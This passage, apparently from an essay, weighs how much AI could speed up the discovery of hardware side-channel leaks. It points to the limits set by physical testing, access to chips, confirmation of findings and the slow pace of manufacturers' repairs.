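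Finding a hardware leak requires both judgement and testing. Deciding that a familiar part of a processor deserves suspicion, as Mike Hamburg did, is a judgement that can't be scored against a known answer. Once somebody has a suspicion, though, a computer can check it by running a test program to see whether it recovers a planted secret. Developers can use such checks as a reward in training, which is how models became good at coding and mathematics. We should therefore expect AI to speed up the search for variants of known leaks before it gets good at finding new kinds.

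### What computing power doesn't speed up

Suppose a project takes eight months of thinking and programming and four months of measurement. If AI makes the thinking and programming a hundred times faster, the project still takes just over four months, so the whole project is only about three times as fast.

Buying more chips makes up for slow, noisy tests, but it doesn't help with studies that need a sensor somebody has to position correctly or a purpose-built rig like the one Mutlu's group used for Rowhammer.

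Access to devices is another limit, and it favours chipmakers. Outsiders can't test a chip until it goes on sale, but its maker can run as many simulations beforehand as it can afford. At that stage, more computing power does speed up the search. Chipmakers could therefore gain more from AI than attackers do, except with leaks that depend on effects the simulation leaves out.

Someone then has to confirm each finding. A result from one machine may come from a faulty part, which may be what happened with the old AMD chip. Even when an effect is real, the chip maker and the people who found it may disagree about whether it is new or worth fixing, as happened with TREVEX.

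Repairs can be slower still, as the 13 months before AMD announced the Transient Scheduler Attacks suggest. Manufacturers can change some processor behaviour through microcode updates, but they can't redesign memory cells in chips they have sold. If AI found fifty leaks in the time it now takes to find one, manufacturers would have to examine and repair all fifty with much the same engineers and test laboratories. Unless AI also sped up that work, unrepaired leaks would pile up, and attackers using similar models might find some of them before they were fixed.
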